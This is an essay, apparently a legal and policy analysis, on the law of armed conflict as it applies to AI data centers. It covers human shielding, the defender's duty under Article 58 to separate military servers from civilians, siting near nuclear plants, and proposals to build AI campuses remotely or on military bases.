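The proportionality rule alone would give a government reason to protect its servers by putting them near as many homes as it could, but two articles of Additional Protocol I restrict this. Article 51(7) bans using civilians to shield a military objective, and Article 58 requires a defender to keep civilians and military objectives apart as far as feasible. Article 58 covers much more of the mixing that happens in practice because, unlike the ban on shielding, it applies regardless of the defender's intent.

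### What counts as human shielding

Article 51(7) forbids using the presence or movements of civilians "to render certain points or areas immune from military operations," particularly to shield military objectives from attack. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes this a war crime in conflicts between states. Quéguiner (2006), in a study of wartime precautions for the International Review of the Red Cross, notes that the statute has no matching crime for civil wars, though he thinks the ban itself applies to them.

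In its study of which rules bind all states as custom, the ICRC found the ban on shielding in many military manuals and criminal codes, and found no official practice contrary to it. Its *Rule 97. Human Shields* concludes that shielding means intentionally putting military objectives and civilians together with "the specific intent of trying to prevent the targeting of those military objectives."

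Most of the cases of human shielding that states have condemned involved moving people to a target. Iraq threatened in 1990 and 1991 to place prisoners of war and civilians at strategic sites. During the Bosnian war, Bosnian Serb forces held UN peacekeepers at ammunition bunkers, a radar site and a communications center that NATO might bomb. The Yugoslavia tribunal treated this as human shielding when it reviewed the indictments of Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić.

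Putting a data center in a city brings the target to civilians instead. Quéguiner thinks Article 51(7) covers this too if the defender does it deliberately, for example by putting a gun in a schoolyard or a residential area. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Human Shields* also counts intentionally moving military targets near civilians as using human shields. Residents can therefore become human shields without being moved.

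### Three governments with servers in a city

Suppose three governments are at war, and each runs its army's targeting software in a commercial data center surrounded by houses. All three data centers are military objectives, and an attack on any of them would kill the same number of nearby residents.

The first government rents the space because it is cheap and has the best chips, which is the usual reason for mixing strategic AI work with civilian infrastructure. It isn't using human shields by the ICRC's definition, since it never intended its neighbors' presence to discourage an attack.

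The second government also rented its space because of the price, but it stayed there after the enemy bombed a similar building. It now knows its neighbors are in danger. That doesn't mean it wants them there, and its army may have nowhere else to run its software. But Quéguiner thinks authorities can break the rule through passive indifference to civilians whose presence happens to protect a target.

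He has volunteers in mind, such as the Yugoslavs who occupied bridges in Belgrade during NATO's 1999 bombing. If people gather on a bridge to protest against the bombing of other bridges, their presence is probably not evidence of the government's intentions. If they camp there for a long time and the authorities leave them alone, he would presume that the authorities want them as shields, even more readily if the armed forces had briefed them.

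People who live beside a data center are harder to move than demonstrators on a bridge, and they have an ordinary reason to be there. Quéguiner cites a military manual that makes a similar allowance for a commander defending a besieged town whose residents have little chance to leave. The neighbors' continued presence therefore seems to be weak evidence that the government intends to use them as shields. The evidence would be stronger if the army had turned down an equally good site on a military base, if officials had stopped the neighbors from leaving, or if the government had moved its software from a base into the city just after the enemy threatened the base.

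The third government chose the city because it expected the enemy not to bomb houses. This is human shielding even if the enemy bombs the building anyway, because Article 51(7) covers attempts. The motive is hard to prove, because the government can write "lower cost" in its records, and the cost may really have been lower. The ICRC's definition doesn't settle cases where officials had both reasons.

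The ban is also limited because it belongs to the law of armed conflict, which applies only once a conflict has begun. A government that built an AI campus in a city to discourage a preventive strike would therefore get the benefit before the ban applied to it. The first missile would start an armed conflict and bring the ban into force, but by then the presence of civilians nearby would have failed to deter the attack. And if the campus had no military user, it probably wouldn't be a military objective. An enemy would have to show that the campus was a lawful target before it could call those civilians human shields.

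Human rights law applies in peacetime and may fill part of this gap. The ICRC notes that this law does not specifically ban human shields, but that using them would violate the right to life. In *Demiray v. Turkey*, brought by a woman who said the authorities had used her husband as a shield, the European Court of Human Rights said that states must sometimes take preventive measures to protect a person for whom they are responsible. A court would have to extend that reasoning considerably to cover everyone living near a data center.

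### Why bank servers are not human shields

Article 51(7), the Rome Statute and the ICRC's rule all concern people. None of them forbids using property as cover, as an army would if it put its software in a desert data center full of bank servers and hoped the enemy would spare the bank. One of Quéguiner's headings mentions civilian objects alongside civilians, but the treaty text he quotes beneath it names only the civilian population and individual civilians.

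The rule refers to civilians' "presence or movements," but the bank's customers and the patients whose hospital keeps its records in the same building may be hundreds of miles away. To argue that an army is using those patients as shields by counting on the enemy's reluctance to harm them, someone would have to treat anyone who relies on a service as "present" wherever its servers are, which isn't a natural use of the word.

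The technicians are in the building to run the servers, and would be there whether or not the army was a customer. But if the army asked the company for a bigger night shift to raise the expected death toll from an attack, it would be using them as human shields.

Article 12(4) of Additional Protocol I separately bans using medical units as shields. A hospital is a medical unit, but a commercial cloud that stores its records probably isn't.

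The law on shielding therefore fits shared clouds badly. An army commits a war crime if it deliberately hides behind thirty occupied houses, but not if it hides behind the bank accounts of a million people. The account holders have to rely on the defender's duty to keep targets away from civilians, which also protects civilian objects.

### What a proven charge changes

An attacker may still strike a target that the defender is shielding with civilians. Quéguiner argues that any other rule would reward the use of shields and encourage more violations. Australia's military manual treats the presence of shields as one of several factors in planning an attack. In 1991 the American president said that Iraq's placing of civilians at strategic sites would not stop US forces from attacking those sites.

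Under Article 51(8), a defender's violation doesn't release the attacker from its own obligations toward civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. The attacker must still look for the least harmful weapon, target and method, so if hacking the targeting software would work as well as a missile, it has to hack the software instead.

The legal scholar Eric David thinks an attacker must also exhaust every lawful means of persuading the defender to withdraw its shields before attacking. Quéguiner calls this a moral condition rather than a legal one, because no treaty or manual requires it and a warning could put the attacker at a military disadvantage.

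Lawyers disagree most about how to count the shields when the attacker weighs civilian harm against military advantage. The British military manual says the enemy's unlawful activity "may be taken into account" in deciding whether the harm was proportionate. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, goes further and says the test for excessive harm "must be relaxed." The reasoning is that if every shield counts in full, a government gains legal protection by breaking the law. Quéguiner accepts that an attacker may consider the enemy's misconduct but insists that proportionality still applies.

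The treaty offers little support for a discount. Article 51(8) preserves the attacker's duties under Article 57, including the duty to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and it makes no exception for shields. A discount is also unfair to the neighbors, who would die because of the site the government chose. People who live beside a secret military cloud can't move away from a danger nobody has told them about. The passages Quéguiner quotes also don't specify how large the discount should be, so two commanders could reach opposite conclusions about the same building.

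Discounting civilian deaths could easily change an attacker's decision. In the original example from the section on attackers' decisions, the attacker spared the city site because the expected costs of striking it were 65 and the expected gain was only 60. Civilian deaths made up 25 of those costs. If the attacker halves the weight it gives each death because it believes the defender is using shields, the deaths add only 12.5 and the total falls to 52.5, so the attacker strikes.

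A government caught using shields may therefore lose much of the protection it hoped for. An attacker that accepts the British or Israeli scholars' reasoning also has a motive to accuse its enemy of shielding, even if the accusation is false.

### An accusation that nobody quite makes

No state seems to have openly accused another of using human shields at a data center. Iran and Russia said the data centers they struck were helping the enemy's armed forces, which is a claim about what the servers were doing rather than why the enemy put them there.

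Moffet and Travers come closest to the charge when they ask whether militaries that use the same clouds as hospitals and schools risk turning the civilian population into a "digital shield," though they don't accuse any particular government of intending this. The phrase also covers people who only depend on the servers, whom the legal definition probably leaves out. Buzatu objects to the effects of sharing, so she doesn't need to prove a motive. She argues that putting military AI in a shared commercial cloud makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target and civilian harm harder to contain.

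States may hold back from making the charge because it is hard to prove. The accuser would need evidence of what the enemy was running in the building and what its officials were thinking. Many possible accusers also share clouds with civilians. In 2009 Israel's foreign ministry, writing about the fighting in Gaza, said the law requires each side not to base operations in or near civilian structures, and warned that using civilian spaces for military purposes makes them legitimate targets. An enemy could cite this statement against any army that rents commercial servers, including Israel's.

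### The duty to separate

*Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (Jensen, 2017) divides Article 58 into three duties, which lawyers call passive precautions. A defender must remove civilians and civilian objects from the vicinity of military objectives, avoid locating military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take any other precautions needed to protect civilians from military operations. All three apply only "to the maximum extent feasible." These precautions also make the attacker's job easier because, as Dahl points out, mixing may leave an attacker unable to tell lawful targets from the people and objects it has to spare.

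A defender can break Article 58 without meaning to harm civilians. After the 2008 war in Georgia, an international inquiry found that South Ossetian fighters had fired from homes and other buildings in the city of Tskhinvali while civilians sheltered in the basements. The fighters may have wanted only solid walls to shoot from, but the inquiry called their conduct a "clear violation" of the duty to avoid placing military objectives in populated areas.

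An army that moves its targeting software into a bank's data center turns the building into a military objective. The army has then located a military objective at that site, even though nobody has built anything or delivered any equipment there. The table applies both rules to the three governments and to a fourth that shares a desert data center with a bank.

| Why the army's software is there | Human shielding? | Breach of Article 58? |
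|---|---|---|
| City data center, chosen for price | No | Yes, if a separate site was feasible |
| City data center, kept after the danger became clear | Probably not, without more evidence | Yes, if moving was feasible |
| City data center, chosen to deter attack | Yes | Yes, if a separate site was feasible |
| Desert data center, shared with a bank to deter attack | No, because the shield is property | Yes, if separating the servers was feasible |

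The last row matters because "densely populated" can be misread as permission to mix military and civilian objects anywhere else. Jensen quotes the law professor Geoffrey Corn warning against that reading. Sasovo, the small Russian town where Ukraine hit a Yandex data center, isn't densely populated, but if the Russian army had been using that building, the duty to keep civilian objects away from military ones would still have applied to the other customers' servers.

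### What is feasible?

Almost everything in Article 58 depends on the word "feasible," which governments have argued about since they signed the treaty. Britain first defined feasible precautions as those practicable in all the circumstances, including circumstances relevant to the success of military operations. According to Quéguiner, this seemed to let armies put their own interests ahead of civilians. When Britain ratified the treaty, it added humanitarian considerations to its definition, and Belgium, Spain and Italy took the same view.

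That argument concerned attackers, but Just Security applies a similar test to defenders, who can also take military success into account. An army can therefore argue that it needs a shared cloud to fight effectively. Israel argues that big technology companies provide advanced chips and storage that it couldn't get from state-owned data centers alone.

An army that needs thousands of the newest chips may have no other supplier, but the argument that separation is impossible is much less convincing for stored files. South Korea keeps its defense files in a separate data center, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. One wealthy country's example doesn't prove that every army can do this, but it makes the claim that separation is impossible hard to defend.

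Security rules are further evidence that a government can keep its computing separate from civilian systems. The Pentagon has paid for government-only clouds to protect Secret information from spies, so it can't easily claim that separation is impractical when the purpose is to protect civilians. It could still argue that separating all its unclassified work would cost too much for too little benefit, which would be true of some of that work, such as park rangers' personnel files.

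Moffet and Travers take a stricter view, arguing that states have a duty to physically separate civilian data centers from those their militaries use for targeting, just as a state may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. The comparison is a good one, but Article 58 is less strict than they suggest, because it only requires states to avoid such locations as far as feasible. UNIDIR leaves open whether feasible precautions require strict physical separation. Just Security suggests that an army that can't avoid sharing data centers could at least stay out of those that hold medical or banking data.

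### Whose duty is it?

Article 58 covers only civilians and civilian objects under the defender's control, so it is hard to apply when the defender uses servers abroad. Israel had no control over the people living near Microsoft's data centers in the Netherlands, or over the Dutch companies whose files were in the same cloud as Unit 8200's archive. The Netherlands did have control, but it wasn't a party to the war in Gaza and may not have known the archive was there. Quite possibly, nobody had a duty under Article 58 to protect those people and companies.

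Just Security concludes that Iran's strikes on the UAE and Bahrain started an armed conflict with each of them. From then on, both governments had to take feasible precautions to protect people in their own territory. If a foreign army had been using the Amazon sites, those precautions would have had to cover the danger created by its work there.

The treaty imposes these duties on the parties to a conflict. Amazon isn't one, though it may know more than either government about which customers share a building. A government would have to pass the duty on through regulation or a contract. UNIDIR asks how to divide the work between the host state, the state that benefits from the data center and the provider. SMEX wants all of them to act, together with the companies that lease the space, so that data centers don't become lawful targets. The companies also have their own reasons to care. *In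 the Line of Fire* (O'Grady, 2026) warns that technology firms in conflict zones face growing risks, including attack and legal liability.

The penalties for ignoring Article 58 are weak. The Rome Statute makes human shielding a war crime but has no separate crime of failing to take passive precautions. Jensen thinks defenders who neglect feasible precautions should face criminal responsibility, partly to correct a perceived imbalance between their burdens and the attacker's. He also expects new technology to make it easier to keep military targets away from civilians, and so to raise the standard of what is feasible.

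In its 1992 report on the Gulf War, the Pentagon objected to the treaty's rule that an attacker in doubt must presume a building is civilian. It argued that the rule shifted the burden from the defender, who knows how a building is being used, to the attacker, who doesn't, and so encouraged defenders to mix military and civilian uses. The Pentagon's current manual accepts the presumption. The old objection has some force for clouds, because a defender can hide military work on a server far more easily than in a school. But without the presumption, the army's secrecy would put the bank and its customers at greater risk.

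### Decisions made in peacetime

Nobody can move a gigawatt AI campus during a war. If Article 58 applied only once fighting had started, a government could build a campus in a city and, once war began, truthfully say that moving it wasn't feasible.

An ICRC commentary quoted by Jensen addresses this loophole. It says that the article, strictly speaking, applies only to parties to a conflict, but that some of the measures belong in peacetime, such as preventing the construction of certain buildings in particular places. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) similarly argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face when war breaks out.

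Lithuania is setting up a large military training area near its borders with Poland and Belarus, and its choice of site helps show what such a decision should involve. Grigaitė examined that choice on an ICRC blog. The armed forces compared seven locations and took population into account. The chosen site reportedly contains twelve residential buildings and one commercial building. But the government's explanatory note seems to count only people inside the boundary. It omits the surrounding communities and the site's distance from power, water and medical facilities.

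Grigaitė thinks states should consider the density of the surrounding population and the weapons an enemy is likely to use, and should explain how they did so. She doesn't claim that Lithuania picked the wrong place. The law sets no minimum distance, and she accepts that it doesn't directly regulate urban planning. For an AI campus, her approach would mean considering the nearest neighborhood and any substation that also supplies a hospital. At Amazon's Indiana site, the assessment would have to cover more than the 2,000 residents of New Carlisle. South Bend, 15 miles away, might matter much more if the enemy lacks accurate missiles.

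Unlike a tank training area, a commercial AI campus usually isn't a military objective from the day it opens, so Article 58 has little bearing on xAI's decision to build in Memphis. It is more relevant to a later decision by the armed forces to run military work there. Still, a government that expects to need a company's chips in a war has good reason to care where the company puts them. Moffet and Travers doubt that anyone is considering this now, because the officials who write building regulations aren't thinking about missile attacks.

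### Data centers beside nuclear plants

Article 56(5) of Additional Protocol I requires parties to a conflict to "endeavour to avoid" locating military objectives near dams, dykes or nuclear power stations. They may put up defenses there, such as air defense batteries, if the only purpose is to protect those sites. A battery that also defended an AI campus next door wouldn't qualify for this exception.

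The rule is needed because a nuclear plant can give nearby sites legal protection. An AI campus doesn't share the plant's own protection, but Article 56 also forbids attacks on other military objectives at or near the plant if those attacks carry the same risk of a deadly release. The article would still allow a strike on the campus accurate enough to put the reactor at no risk, but it would forbid a less accurate one.

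This protection ends if the campus regularly, significantly and directly supports military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. A campus that runs targeting software every day might lose the protection, at least if the attacker couldn't hack it or cut its power. A campus that is training a model for future use would probably keep it. On paper, then, a government could protect a military training run better by putting it beside a reactor than by putting it beside houses. "Endeavour" is fairly weak wording for a rule meant to discourage this.

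### Treaty and custom

China, Russia, Ukraine, the UAE and Bahrain have joined Additional Protocol I, so all these articles bind them as treaty law. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined, so only the parts that have become customary international law bind them.

The ban on human shields is customary law. The United States itself called Iraq's use of shields a war crime in 1990 and 1991, and both the American and Israeli military manuals contain the ban. The main duties in Article 58 are probably custom too. The Yugoslavia tribunal said so in 2000, adding that no state seemed to contest them, including states that hadn't ratified the treaty. A US Navy handbook includes a duty to remove civilians from the vicinity of likely targets. The customary version may be slightly weaker, since the ICRC's rules on removing civilians and avoiding populated areas apply "to the extent feasible,"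 while the treaty says "to the maximum extent feasible."

Article 56(5) is harder to apply to states outside the treaty. The United States has a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and no treaty obliges it to keep military work out of that campus. Any obligation would have to come from the general duty to take feasible precautions, which is reason enough to run the Pentagon's software somewhere else.

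The International Criminal Court is unlikely to enforce the ban on shielding against the leading AI powers. The United States, China, Russia, Israel and Iran have not joined the court, and a government would normally place a data center in its own territory, where the court has no jurisdiction over a non-member. Many states have made human shielding a crime under their own laws, but a government would have to prosecute its own officials for choosing the site.

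## The proposal to build AI data centers far from cities

Courts are unlikely to punish a government for putting AI work among civilians, so the choice of site is mostly a policy decision. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centers in remote areas, so that an attack "would not put cities into the crossfire."

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers far from cities as one of several measures to keep MAIM, the standoff in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, from turning into a wider war. They don't claim that distance will prevent an attack. Elsewhere they argue against running a government superintelligence project in a desert compound, because satellites would easily spot it and a rival could attack it first. The two passages are more consistent than they look, because a remote data center is supposed to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks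 and colleagues also want governments to agree not to fortify their sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses so that each remained exposed to the other's missiles.

### Missile silos and city avoidance

Hendrycks and colleagues base the recommendation on Cold War practice. They write that the superpowers intentionally placed missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers, and they call this principle city avoidance.

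The American record on keeping nuclear forces away from cities is more mixed. The Air Force put its Minuteman missiles, the bulk of its land-based force, in thinly populated parts of the northern plains and Missouri, but it also wanted them out of range of Soviet submarines and close to existing air bases. Its 54 Titan II missiles, which were larger, were in silos around Tucson, Wichita and Little Rock. Command facilities were even closer to cities. The Pentagon is across the river from Washington, the Strategic Air Command ran its bombers and missiles from a base outside Omaha, and the air defense headquarters was inside a mountain next to Colorado Springs. The Soviet Union also kept much of its high command in and around Moscow.

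Cold War strategists also tended to use "city avoidance" to mean a way of aiming weapons. In 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed that the United States should strike Soviet forces rather than Soviet cities in a nuclear war, hoping the Soviets would do the same. That idea depended on the attacker's restraint. A country can make restraint easier by keeping targets out of its cities, since an enemy can't destroy a command post inside a city and still spare the city, but this doesn't guarantee that the enemy will choose restraint.

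The best-known American case of moving military sites away from cities is the Sentinel missile defense system. The Johnson administration announced it in 1967 as a way to stop a small Chinese missile attack with nuclear-armed interceptors, and the Army picked sites near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other large cities. Residents feared that the warheads might explode by accident or attract a Soviet attack, and by early 1969 they were crowding into public meetings to object. That March, President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment to defend missile silos in sparsely populated states.

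Nixon also had strategic reasons for moving the sites away from cities, and interceptors that guard silos have to be near the silos. But the Army's planners had been willing to put likely targets in the suburbs until residents objected, so the move was at least partly a response to public pressure.

Local opposition may now also push data centers away from cities. *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, published in the left-wing magazine In These Times, reports that voters passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers in the 2026 midterm elections. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) cites an August poll in which about three in five US adults opposed new data centers in their area. Opponents talk mainly about water, electricity and pollution. If they drive AI campuses into the desert, the campuses will be farther from people, even if no one gave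 much thought to missile attacks.

Placing missile silos in remote areas would not have kept civilians safe in a nuclear war. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, estimated that a Soviet attack on the silos alone could kill between 2 million and 20 million Americans, mostly through radioactive fallout carried by the wind. A conventional missile strike on a data center would not produce such fallout, so distance should protect civilians better from that kind of attack than it would have from a nuclear attack on silos.

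### Who would want a remote site

Delaney gives the same advice, but only to people who would rather live with MAIM than see the United States race to superintelligence. He suggests building data centers away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that a rival could sabotage them with fewer deaths and less risk of escalation. He also suggests stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then monitor a project and stop it by hacking, which would make them less likely to use missiles.

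Delaney gives nearly the opposite advice to people who would rather see the United States race ahead, suggesting that they harden data centers in advance and invest in training models across many sites, in case AI development has to go underground.

A government that is ahead therefore has little reason to adopt the first list on its own, because it would make its project easier to stop and get nothing in return. The 1972 treaty limited both sides, and a promise to keep AI data centers remote and unfortified would probably have to limit both sides too.

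A remote site can also be heavily defended. A government determined to win the race might choose an empty desert because it has room for air defenses and a wide perimeter, and because strangers are easy to notice there. This would reduce the death toll from an attack, as Delaney wants, without leaving the data center vulnerable. A remote site is therefore poor evidence that a government accepts MAIM.

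### Whether fewer deaths invite more attacks

An attack that would kill few people is easier to order, so moving a project to the desert can lead to a strike that would not otherwise happen, as in the earlier example. Delaney accepts this risk, arguing that a strike on a remote site is less likely to start a wider war, presumably because a government is under less pressure to retaliate when fewer of its citizens have died.

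Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in September 2007 supports both the objection and the reply. Syria was building the reactor in secret in a thinly populated area near the Euphrates. Israel destroyed it overnight and said nothing in public, which allowed Syria's president to ignore the attack without being humiliated. Syria denied building a reactor, cleared away the rubble and did not retaliate. The remote location probably made the strike easier both to order and to ignore. But Syria was much weaker than Israel and had its own reasons for secrecy. An American president could not pretend that nothing had happened to a data center that anyone can see in commercial satellite images.

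To compare the two effects with invented numbers, suppose, as before, that a strike kills 500 people at a city site and 20 at a remote one, and that a wider war would kill a million.

| Chance that a strike starts a wider war | Expected deaths per strike, city | Expected deaths per strike, remote | Break-even ratio of remote strikes to city strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at both sites | 500 | 20 | 25 |
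| 10% for the city, 5% for the remote site | 100,500 | 50,020 | About 2 |
| 10% at both sites | 100,500 | 100,020 | About 1 |

If strikes never lead to a wider war, the remote site saves lives unless attackers would hit it more than 25 times as often as the city site. If a wider war is possible, deaths near the data center hardly affect the answer, which depends mainly on whether distance reduces the chance of a war by more than it increases the chance of a strike. In the last row, distance doesn't reduce the chance of a war, so even a slightly higher chance of attack would make the remote site more dangerous.

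Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, but the objection seems fairly weak in the two situations that matter most. In peacetime, fear of nuclear retaliation protects an American or Chinese project far more than the presence of a few hundred bystanders does, so building away from them probably wouldn't change a rival's decision. In a war already under way, strikes are more common and the attacker may well care about bystanders, but there is less new escalation to fear. The first row is then the closest guide, and it favors the remote site by a wide margin.

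The calculation covers only lives and leaves out the risk to the project. A project in the desert may be more likely to be lost to an attack, so a government that values it highly enough could prefer the city. It would then be using its citizens as protection, which the law on human shields forbids once a war has begun.

### What a remote site needs

Training suits remote places because no customer is waiting for an answer. The chips need very fast connections to each other, but the site's outside connection mainly brings in data and sends out the finished model.

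Distance matters more for running a finished model for users than for training one, though the delay is often too short to be a problem. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a round trip to a data center 2,000 kilometers away takes at least 20 milliseconds. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's reply won't notice that delay, but it might matter for a system that shoots down missiles. A bank that copies every transaction between data centers as it happens also needs those data centers fairly close together, which is one reason Amazon keeps a region's zones within 100 kilometers of each other. Ordinary cloud regions therefore have a stronger reason to be near cities than AI campuses do.

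Cables add little to the cost of a remote data center. Amazon's plan for its government regions would cost about $38 billion per gigawatt. At rough industry prices, 100 miles of buried fiber costs around $10 million and 100 miles of high-voltage line around $300 million, which together come to less than 1 percent of the cost of one gigawatt. Delay is a bigger problem, because a long transmission line can take a decade to approve and build. A company racing its competitors won't wait that long if it can generate power from gas on the site. Near El Paso, for example, Oracle wants to power a campus called Project Jupiter with 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

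Alaska offers plenty of distance and cold air for cooling. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* reports that the Air Force has invited companies to build on three of its bases there. The bases apparently include Clear Space Force Station, which is about 80 miles from Fairbanks, according to CoStar. The executive order behind such offers targets projects of at least 100 megawatts. Twelve projects of that minimum size would need 1.2 gigawatts, but the grid that connects Anchorage and Fairbanks has a peak demand of less than 1 gigawatt, so the companies would have to bring nearly all their own power.

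In dry places, the problem is finding enough water for cooling. The Army's own documents rate the water risk in El Paso as "extremely high." Cooling systems that recirculate their water use less of it but tend to use more electricity.

Building a remote campus also takes thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other tradespeople, and if the nearest town is small, the developer has to house them or bring them in from far away. Once the campus is running, it needs far fewer workers. A preventive strike during construction could therefore kill many more people than a strike on the finished site, even though the site looks empty on a population map.

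### Connections that distance doesn't cut

Distance protects people near the explosion but not a data center's customers, as millions of Russians found when Ukraine hit a Yandex site in the small town of Sasovo. To protect customers, companies would have to keep services that people rely on off the remote campus, or at least run them in separate buildings with copies elsewhere. They have a good reason not to, because chips that would otherwise sit idle between training runs can earn money by answering customers' questions.

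A remote data center can also share a power grid with a city. The Army wants a data center complex at Fort Bliss, a base in El Paso, that would need 3 gigawatts by 2029. The local utility, El Paso Electric, has about 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity, and its 460,000 customers have never used much more than 2.3 gigawatts at once, according to the Texas Tribune. As of April 2026, the Army had not decided whether to connect the complex to the utility's grid. If it does, an enemy could try to stop the data center by attacking the power plants and lines that also supply the city.

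Even an attack on the data center alone might affect the grid, because supply and demand have to stay in balance. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, leaving the grid with a surplus of about 1.5 gigawatts. Operators kept the system stable, but a missile that shut down a 3-gigawatt complex would remove twice as much demand from a much smaller system.

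### Data centers on military bases

The US Army is trying a version of separation by leasing land on its bases to private data center companies. The plan began with four bases: Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas. DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations* describes 50-year leases, with rent in cash or in kind.

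In March 2026 the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the investment firm Carlyle would build on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and the data center company CyrusOne on 1,201 acres at Dugway. *In These Times* reports that Carlyle has since leased the Fort Bliss land. In November the Army offered land at nine bases, again including Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, with bids due by January 18, 2027. Cook reports that these leases would run for 25 years and that the Army will reject any proposal for a data center without a power plant.

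The Army's stated reasons for hosting data centers on its land don't include protecting civilians. It told bidders that it wanted to maximize its financial return. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, talked about protecting the servers. CoStar describes federal land as a way for developers to get around the land shortages and permit disputes that slow projects elsewhere.

The Washington Times (2026) reports that in exchange for each lease, the Army will also receive a dedicated share of the computing power for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems. At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, and the military would have a more secure part of the data center. Officials have mentioned drone warfare and targeting as uses for AI, and Taylor said such a facility could also hold soldiers' pay records. If the Army's servers are in the same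 building as Carlyle's, an enemy at war with the United States could treat the whole building as a military objective.

Dugway is far from most people, but the Fort Bliss site is at the edge of the base, beside El Paso, a city of about 680,000. Ralph Carrasco, a local opponent, told In These Times that the Army was putting the data center "far away from their soldiers." El Paso's congresswoman complained to the secretary of the Army that the site adjoins residential neighborhoods (Escobar 2026). Army representatives had told her that sites farther inside the base could interfere with training and testing, which she found hard to accept because Fort Bliss is larger than Rhode Island. They had also told her that they hadn't finished assessing how to protect the site from attack.

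The site is also next to Camp East Montana, an immigrant detention center. A warning before a strike might save people in nearby houses, but it would be of little use to detainees unless their guards evacuated them in time.

Putting a data center on a base also exposes its civilian staff and customers to attacks on nearby military targets. Fort Bliss is home to an armored division. The nine bases in the November offer include several depots and Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, where a South Korean-owned company is to build a $1.3 billion munitions factory. A strike that missed the factory could hit a data center next door and harm its customers, even if the enemy never meant to. Delaney advised building away from both civilian infrastructure and critical military infrastructure, and these sites at best meet only the first condition.

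Clear Space Force Station may be the worst site, even though it is among the most remote. It hosts radars that detect missiles heading toward the United States. An enemy that fired at an AI campus there might want only to stop a training run, but American commanders could easily conclude that it was trying to disable the radars before a nuclear attack. Building there would keep the campus away from civilians but increase the risk of the wider war that this distance was supposed to prevent.

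The power plants also connect the data centers to the base. Cook reports that if the public grid fails, the leased site must be able to restore power within an hour and keep it on for at least 14 days. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes this as a requirement to keep the base itself running. A plant built mainly for commercial chips would then also be the base's emergency power supply, so an enemy would have a military reason to attack it regardless of what the chips are used for.

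Developers at Fort Bliss and Dugway must supply their own power and water so that they don't burden public systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers at Fort Bliss*. That would disconnect the data centers from the city's electricity. But The Washington Times reports that the developers may be able to sell surplus power to civilian grids. If a town came to rely on that surplus, an attack on the power plant could affect the base, the data center and the town.

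The Air Force offers land on similar terms but doesn't ask for computing power in return. Its *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* explains that the sites are primarily for commercial use, and that the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees any use of its own. Such a data center might do no military work and still be inside a military fence. An attacker should check what it does, but could easily mistake it for a military data center. A U.S. Army page for investors makes that mistake even easier by offering to lease land for "dual-use projects like data centers and industrial parks."

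### Separation without distance

A government can also protect civilians without moving data centers far from them, starting by giving the armed forces their own buildings. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and secure data centers to house them, DefenseScoop reports. If all the money bought capacity at the price of Amazon's government regions, it would pay for nearly 800 megawatts. That is a lot of computing, but less than the largest commercial site already has, and the Pentagon would also have to keep replacing the chips.

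Dedicated buildings for military AI work would keep the computer systems of banks and hospitals out of a lawful target. But an enemy could identify a building with one military tenant more easily than a few racks in a commercial cloud. Dedicated buildings also don't help with models that companies train for general use. If a frontier model matters to the armed forces, an enemy may want to destroy the commercial site that is training its successor, even when the current version runs in a military building.

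Giving an AI campus its own power supply protects the public only if that supply shares no infrastructure with the public one. A campus with its own gas turbines may still share a pipeline with a city's power plants and heating systems. A campus with no grid connection is also easier to shut down, because it has no backup if its turbines fail. Its owner will want a connection for emergencies, which gives an enemy another reason to attack the public supply. The owner could avoid this by building extra generators, at considerable cost.

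Civilian backups probably protect the most people for the money. Yandex customers with automatic backups kept all their data, regardless of the attackers' intentions or whether they obeyed the law. Governments can require backups for the services people need most. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already makes banks plan for the failure of their technology suppliers. But the services would also need spare servers, which are expensive to keep idle, and backups don't protect people who live next to a data center.

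A government that relied on its civilians to deter attacks would have a perverse reason to neglect backups, since attackers wouldn't be deterred by the prospect of an outage that civilians didn't notice. Requiring backups is a fairly cheap way for a government to show that it isn't relying on civilians for protection.

A government could publish a list of data centers that do no military work and promise to keep it accurate, which would cost even less. An enemy would have little reason to believe the list without inspections, and a cloud company can move military software into a listed building in minutes. An accurate list would also help the enemy find the military sites by elimination.

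Hendrycks and colleagues also make a more ambitious proposal. They suggest that rivals use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that governments can tell a dangerous AI project from a data center that only runs consumer services. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over each other's territory. They also suggest that AI systems could do the inspections, examining code on site and reporting only whether a developer was keeping its commitments. Inspections could spare many ordinary data centers in peacetime. They would be much harder to carry out in a war, when neither side is likely to admit the other's inspectors, whether human or AI.

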